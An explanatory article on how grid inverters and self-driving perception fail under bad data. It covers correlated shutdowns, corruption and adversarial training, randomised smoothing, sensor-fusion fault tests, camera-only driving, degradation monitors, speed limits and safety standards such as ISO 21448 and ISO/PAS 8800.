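Simpler estimates can be accurate when the size of the loss is known. Between 2012 and 2015, for every 1,344 MW the western grid lost, its frequency settled about 0.1 Hz lower, after first dipping about 1.5 times as far. By this rule, a loss of 1,178 MW would cause a dip from 60 Hz to 59.866 Hz, almost exactly the 59.867 Hz that instruments recorded during the Blue Cut Fire. Engineers could predict how the grid would respond to the loss of the solar plants, but they had not predicted that the plants would disconnect.

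NERC found the same weakness in the ten disturbances it reviewed, where poor models and studies had not predicted how badly the plants would perform. A method that is 97% accurate on a simulated grid is therefore likely to be less accurate on a real one, and only field data could show how much less.

### Many devices with the same error

A single inverter that shuts down by mistake does almost no harm, unlike a car that fails to detect a pedestrian, which can kill someone. Grid operators hold reserves for the sudden loss of their largest source of power, and a fault that removes one small plant barely affects the frequency. The danger comes from errors with a shared cause, because they can shut down many inverters at once.

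Suppose a grid has 1,000 inverters of 1 MW each, and each has a 1% chance of shutting down by mistake during a fault. If the mistakes are independent, the grid loses about 10 MW per fault and almost never more than 20. If all the inverters have the same setting and respond to the same jump in phase, the grid loses nothing in 99 faults out of 100 and all 1,000 MW in the remaining one. The average loss is 10 MW in both cases, so testing one inverter at a time couldn't distinguish them.

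Robotaxis with the same software can also repeat a mistake, as seven of Waymo's did at Bay Area roadworks. But they arrived one after another, which in principle gives a company time to stop the rest. A grid disturbance reaches hundreds of plants within a few cycles, and all of them respond before an operator sees the first alarm. The control room's record may also be inaccurate. Southern California Edison's figures for the Blue Cut Fire came from a system that sampled output about once every four seconds, so NERC warned that the true loss could have been larger.

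But the grid can often recover from such an error. About two-thirds of the lost solar output returned within five minutes of the Blue Cut fault. Most of the rest stayed off until the next day, reportedly because the grid operator had ordered the plants to limit their output. The consequences become severe only if the loss exceeds the reserves, which is more likely when inverters supply more of the power. At the time of the March 2024 disturbance, solar plants were producing the equivalent of 60% of demand on the Californian operator's grid.

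Customers' equipment can cause the opposite problem, a sudden loss of demand, which leaves the grid with too much power and raises its frequency. *Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling*, by MRO, the reliability body for the American Midwest and parts of Canada, cites a disturbance after which several large data centres disconnected, removing 1,500 MW of demand. The data centres, like the solar plants, were separate installations, which planners who set reserves for single failures would treat as independent.

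## Trials of remedies

Unlike solar inverters, cars cannot wait several seconds for a bad reading to pass. Carmakers therefore have to train perception software to tolerate bad data, add other sensors, detect when a sensor has become unreliable, or limit where and when the car drives.

### Training on corrupted data

Developers can damage copies of their training recordings, keep the original labels and train the model on both versions. They simulate most of this damage because, as Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) note in *ReaLiTy and LADS*, existing lidar collections rarely show the same scene in different weather.

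In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) made one damaged copy of every clean lidar frame. They removed, added or randomly shifted points, scattered clutter through the scene, or simulated rain or snow, always at the fourth of five severity levels. They tested two detectors, PointRCNN and SECOND, on two public driving datasets, KITTI and ONCE. The table shows average precision for cars before and after they retrained the full-size detectors on equal parts clean and damaged frames.

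| Detector and recordings | Clean, before | Clean, after | Corrupted, before | Corrupted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, KITTI | 80.7% | 80.0% | 61.0% | 64.7% |
| SECOND, KITTI | 81.6% | 78.0% | 62.2% | 67.8% |
| PointRCNN, ONCE | 43.8% | 43.5% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| SECOND, ONCE | 68.7% | 69.7% | 35.9% | 46.3% |

Retraining recovered between 19% and 38% of the accuracy lost to the damage. The effect on clean frames ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 1.0.

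The benefit was smallest for distant cars. On ONCE, PointRCNN's score on damaged frames rose by 15 points for cars within 30 metres, 6.5 points between 30 and 50 metres, and 0.1 points beyond 50 metres. Distant objects return few lidar points even without damage, and training cannot restore missing ones.

Han and colleagues' own method adds two steps. They narrow the network to make it faster, and they show it the frames in a fixed order, ending with those whose detections change most under damage. Compared with a random order, the fixed order alone raised the full-size PointRCNN's score from 64.9% to 67.1% on damaged frames and from 79.6% to 82.1% on clean frames.

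The paper gives no pedestrian scores for the retrained full-size detectors, and its complete method had mixed results on pedestrians. On KITTI, PointRCNN improved on both clean and damaged frames, but SECOND's score rose only from 36.9% to 37.7% on damaged frames and fell from 51.2% to 45.0% on clean ones. The narrower network may account for some of that drop, but a car that used this version of SECOND mostly in clear weather would detect pedestrians less accurately overall.

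Han and colleagues tested their detectors on the same six kinds of damage they had used in training, so the gains may not carry over to other disturbances. An older experiment on photographs suggests that such training can even make a model less accurate under some of them. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that training on random pixel noise makes a model rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and shade. This improves accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur, which mostly affect fine detail, but reduces it in fog and low contrast, which mostly affect the broad patterns.

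Training on random noise with the same mix of broad and fine variation as simulated fog lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest fog and from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest. The noise matched the fog's statistics but did not reproduce the way fog fades whatever is in the picture. Training on a varied set of image changes improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, tested how well detectors that combine lidar and radar work in real weather they were not trained on. They trained the detectors on recordings from normal weather, rain and sleet, then tested them in those conditions and in fog, snow and overcast weather. Two leading detectors did worse in the unfamiliar weather than when their training had included it. Li and colleagues' own method uses the radar data to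 adjust the features the network extracts from a degraded lidar scan, so that they resemble features from a clear day. Its average precision was 41.9% in fog and 26.3% in heavy snow, against 36.7% and 21.9% for the better of the two existing detectors in each case. In rain, which the training had covered, it scored slightly lower (41.8% against 43.6%).

These scores do not show which weather is hardest, because the recordings come from different scenes. On a measure that ignores height, one of the existing detectors scored 81.3% in fog and 68.3% in normal weather, so the fog recordings were probably easier in other respects.

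### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses deliberately chosen damage instead of random damage. At each step, software searches for the small change to a picture that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to label the changed picture correctly.

This can work well against familiar attacks, as it did for the model that assesses a power grid's stability. But a model that withstands every attack its developers tried may still fail against a stronger one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

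Adversarial training can make a model worse at handling ordinary image corruptions. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on images with the most severe loss of contrast. They found that training on random noise gave better results across the whole set of corruptions, but *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports the opposite. Both studies found that either kind of training makes a model less accurate in fog and low contrast, which are common on roads.

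### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that does not depend on which attacks the developers tried. Software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, has the model label them all, and reports the most common label. A small change to the original picture shifts all the copies slightly, which can alter only a limited share of the labels. If the most common label has a large enough lead, no change below a certain size can change the result.

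Cohen and colleagues proved that this size, the guaranteed radius, is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. p₁ is the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p₂ is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, as in the earlier formula for the distance to the nearest error. R measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.

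Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model labels 90% of the noisy copies "stop sign" and 5% "speed limit". Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.64, so R is 0.25 × 2.92, or 0.73. An attacker could change a single pixel value by up to 186 of its 255 grey levels without altering the result. If the attacker spread the change evenly over a picture with 150,528 values, each value could change by only about half a grey level.

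Nobody can calculate p₁ and p₂ exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates them from a sample of noisy copies and allows for the uncertainty. Even if 100 copies all receive the same label, a tester can be 99.9% confident only that p₁ is above 93.3%, which limits the radius to 0.75 at this noise level. A larger radius needs more copies, and a moving car has little time to process them. If each copy took one millisecond, 1,000 copies would take a second, and a car travelling at 30 metres a second would by then be halfway to a person who had been 60 metres ahead.

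The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet photographs. The last column gives the share of pictures with a correct label and a guaranteed radius at least as large as the one in the first column.

| Radius | Noise, σ | Correct with no attack | Correct and guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

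More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. For handwritten digits at a radius of 0.75, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists a guaranteed accuracy of 69.0% for the original method and 96.9% for a newer one. Another approach removes most of the added noise before a strong standard classifier labels the picture. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) develops this approach further.

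Some driving software labels every pixel in a picture as road, person or vehicle. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), applying the original method to each pixel separately would take too many samples.

The guarantee is of little use in fog. If fog changed every pixel value by 0.2, the total change would be 0.2 × √150,528, or about 78, which is more than 100 times the radius of 0.73 in the example. Even a light haze that changed every value by 0.01 would produce a total change about five times the radius. In both cases the label might still be correct, but the guarantee would not cover it.

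The software can also calculate a new radius for the foggy picture itself, but this shows only that small further changes would not alter the label. If fog has hidden a pedestrian and nearly every noisy copy gets the label "empty road", the software will guarantee the wrong answer with a large radius.

### Sensor fusion with a faulty sensor

Fusion can make up for a weak sensor, but it can also spread one sensor's error to the combined result. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults in Baidu's Apollo driving software. They ran each fault in 100 traffic scenarios and counted a safety violation only if the car drove the same scenario safely without the fault. Violations were collisions, blocking other traffic, speeding, running a red light and failing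 to reach the destination.

| Fault | Camera, average violations | Lidar, average violations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor knocked to a different angle | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor knocked out of position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Worst fault for that sensor | 34.2 (broken lens) | 95.0 (different angle) |
| Least harmful fault for that sensor | 0.2 (mist on the lens) | 51.0 (faulty internal circuits) |

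Even the least harmful lidar fault caused more violations than the worst camera fault. Apollo evidently relied on lidar to locate obstacles, so the lidar could compensate for a misaligned camera, but not the reverse.

A misaligned lidar is hard to deal with because its points look no noisier than usual. If it turns by two degrees, an object 60 metres away appears 2.1 metres to one side, more than half the width of a typical lane. Suppose the fusion software weights each sensor by its usual precision, and the typical error is 0.1 metres for the lidar and 1 metre for the camera. The lidar then gets 100 times the camera's weight, and the combined position is wrong by almost the full 2.1 metres. The two sensors disagree by only about twice the camera's typical error, which is weak evidence of a fault in a single frame. The fault would become clear if the software compared many objects over many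 frames.

The camera mattered more for tasks that lidar cannot do. When a colour fault gave the image a reddish tint, Apollo misidentified green lights as red and stopped. With a yellowish tint, it misidentified yellow lights as green and drove through. Lidar could not help correct these errors because it does not measure the colour of a traffic light.

Strong light was especially dangerous when it affected both sensors at once, because each lost the data that the other needed. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests similar cases, in which snow, fog or motion blur affects the camera and lidar data together.

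Tian and colleagues also reproduced some of the failures with a real car. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved the lidar and shone a powerful torch at the sensors, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, between 60% and 92% of the selected failures happened again, and strong light caused them most reliably.

Software searched for the fault settings that caused the most danger, and the real car repeated only scenarios that had already failed in simulation, so none of these figures is a failure rate for ordinary driving. The ranking of the sensors also depends on Apollo's design. A system that relied mainly on cameras might tolerate a crooked lidar but fail with a crooked camera.

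### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla gave up radar in 2021, whereas Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Elon Musk argued in August 2025 that extra sensors make a car less safe, because the software cannot determine which reading is correct when the sensors conflict. Tesla also argues that vision is enough, since roads are designed for people, who drive mainly by sight.

Tesla's most specific evidence comes from a June 2021 talk by Andrej Karpathy, who then led its AI work. In one example, the radar repeatedly lost and regained track of a car braking hard ahead, while the camera software tracked it smoothly. In another, the radar detected a bridge over the road, and the older system slowed down as if for a stationary obstacle. Tian and colleagues' results support the general point, since a misaligned lidar spoiled Apollo's driving even though the cameras were working.

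Tesla chose these examples, and they do not show how often radar helped. The bridge problem is also partly specific to older radars, which do not measure height, unlike newer "4D" radars such as those in Li and colleagues' tests. Removing radar did not by itself end unnecessary braking, which Tesla later had to reduce with software updates.

Critics of Tesla's approach argue that radar and lidar are valuable because they fail in different conditions from cameras. In tests by Perez and colleagues, darkness hampered the camera but not the radar. In Tempe, Uber's radar detected the pedestrian more than three seconds before she became visible in the forward camera's video. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns crashes in glare, fog and dust, but it has not established that radar would have prevented them.

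The comparison with human drivers partly supports Tesla, because it shows that sight can be enough in good visibility for a driver who understands the scene well. But people can't see far in thick fog either, so a camera-only car that matched them would still have to slow down as much as a careful driver does.

Whether adding radar improves accuracy depends largely on whether the fusion software can identify which sensor is wrong. If it can, the radar provides evidence in fog that no camera could supply; otherwise, the radar adds its own errors. To find out whether radar helps, a manufacturer would have to run the same cars with and without it, adapt the software to each version, and count both misses and false alarms in clear and poor visibility. The answer may also differ between supervised cars and robotaxis.

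### Detecting a degraded sensor

Degradation detection lets the car warn the driver, rely on another sensor or slow down before bad data causes an error, but it does not improve the sensor data.

Aher's *DRIVE-C* (2026) is a public dataset for testing such software. It contains ten clean driving clips of about four seconds each and 600 damaged copies, made with 12 kinds of damage at five severities. Every clip has a health index between 0 and 1, calculated from the kind and severity of the damage. In *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026), Aher explains that the index multiplies the effects of different kinds of damage, so one severe fault dominates. In a simplified version, a camera that scored 0.9 for focus, 0.9 for exposure and 0.1 for a blocked lens would have an index of 0.08, whereas the average of its scores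 would be 0.63.

The baseline model, PerceptionHealthNet, predicts the index from the video frames. Across all 610 clips, the correlation between its predictions and the correct values was only 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. The table shows the results for six kinds of damage.

| Damage | Correlation with the correct index | Average prediction, mildest damage | Average prediction, heaviest damage |
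|---|---|---|---|
| Underexposure | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Motion blur | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Fog | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Defocus blur | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Sensor noise | −0.16 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

On average, the model scored clips with the heaviest sensor noise as healthier than clean clips, which averaged 0.38. It scored two clean night clips at only 0.15 and 0.18, apparently because it confused natural darkness with darkened corners. A car that handed over control whenever the predicted score fell below 0.2 would do so on those two night drives, but usually not in heavy sensor noise. It would also hand over control in a slight haze, because even the mildest fog, which Aher describes as barely perceptible, scored close to zero.

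This is a baseline for others to improve on. Its ten source clips are too few for precise conclusions, and all three night clips come from cloudy city streets. The correct index measures how much damage Aher added, not how much worse a pedestrian detector became. Lambertenghi and colleagues' car finished its route despite strong random pixel noise, so it might sometimes be correct for a monitor to ignore noise.

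Defocus blur is a more worrying gap. A slightly defocused lens can blur away a person at 60 metres, who fills few pixels, while nearby cars and the road surface still look normal. This leaves the detector with little evidence of the person, and a monitor using the same image with little sign that anything is missing. The monitor has no sharp copy for comparison, and an image with little fine detail could equally show a smooth road under a grey sky. Both programs may also have been trained on the same simulated fog and so fail together in real fog.

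A monitor is more likely to notice such a problem if it uses other information. The car could compare its cameras with its radar, or check whether it detects road signs at the distances where its map says they should be visible. If it normally recognises signs at 80 metres but now does so only at 30, visibility has probably fallen, even if the picture looks normal. This check fails on roads with few signs or when the map is outdated, but these causes are largely unrelated to the camera.

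### Operating limits

A car that can't see far can still drive safely if it goes slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. The table uses the stopping-distance formula from Vassilev and colleagues' stop-sign tests. It assumes a reaction time of one second and a friction coefficient of 0.75 on a dry road and 0.25 on a wet one.

| Distance at which the car reliably detects an obstacle | Highest safe speed, dry road | Highest safe speed, wet road |
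|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 113 km/h | 71 km/h |
| 60 m | 83 km/h | 53 km/h |
| 30 m | 53 km/h | 35 km/h |

At 108 km/h on a dry road, a car needs about 92 metres to stop. If it first detects a person beside a broken-down vehicle from 60 metres away, it cannot stop in time, even if its software works perfectly from then on. It has to steer away or rely on the person not stepping into the road.

Slowing down therefore compensates directly for the loss of range, whatever caused it. But a trip at 53 km/h takes over 50% longer than one at 83 km/h, and a slow car on a fast road may be hit from behind. Choosing a safe speed also requires an estimate of the car's current detection range, which again depends on detecting degradation.

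A driverless car can stop if conditions become too bad, but stopping in a live traffic lane can be deadly. Pulling over also carries risk. In San Francisco, a Cruise car injured a woman it had already hit when it tried to pull over. Stopping is safer if the car starts looking for a suitable place while it can still see well enough to reach one.

An operator can avoid this decision by keeping its cars off the road when it expects bad weather, as Waymo did on flood-prone roads after its recall. The amount of service lost depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose conditions are too dangerous in 2% of hours, and a warning system detects 90% of those hours but also flags 5% of the safe ones. The service shuts down for 6.7% of the time, and almost three-quarters of that is unnecessary. The cars still drive in dangerous conditions 0.2% of the time. A stricter setting would reduce that figure but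 strand more passengers in safe weather, and some of them might then drive themselves.

### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise even when every part works as designed, such as low sun blinding a working camera or a detector missing a person in a plastic poncho. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting a Level 2 system too much.

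Under ISO 21448, developers must identify the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and judge whether the resulting risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must improve the system or restrict its use. They must then show through tests that the remaining risk from known dangerous situations is low enough. They must also search for unknown ones, for example by driving long distances in varied conditions, and argue that those still undiscovered pose an acceptable risk. This last claim is the hardest to prove, because developers cannot design a test for a situation they don't know exists. The work continues after the cars go on sale, because new triggering conditions may turn up on the road.

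ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to machine learning. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be issued faster than a full ISO standard.) Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component from the dangers of the whole vehicle, then show that their training and test data suit those requirements and the car's expected driving conditions. For a pedestrian detector, that would include evidence of how well the data cover dusk, rain and unusual clothing, and how the detector performs in each. Developers combine this evidence into a structured safety argument and plan how to monitor the system in use.

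Neither document sets a minimum average precision, requires a car to have radar or lists the weather in which it may drive. The manufacturer proposes the limits and must justify them, so two companies could follow the same standards and accept quite different risks in fog.
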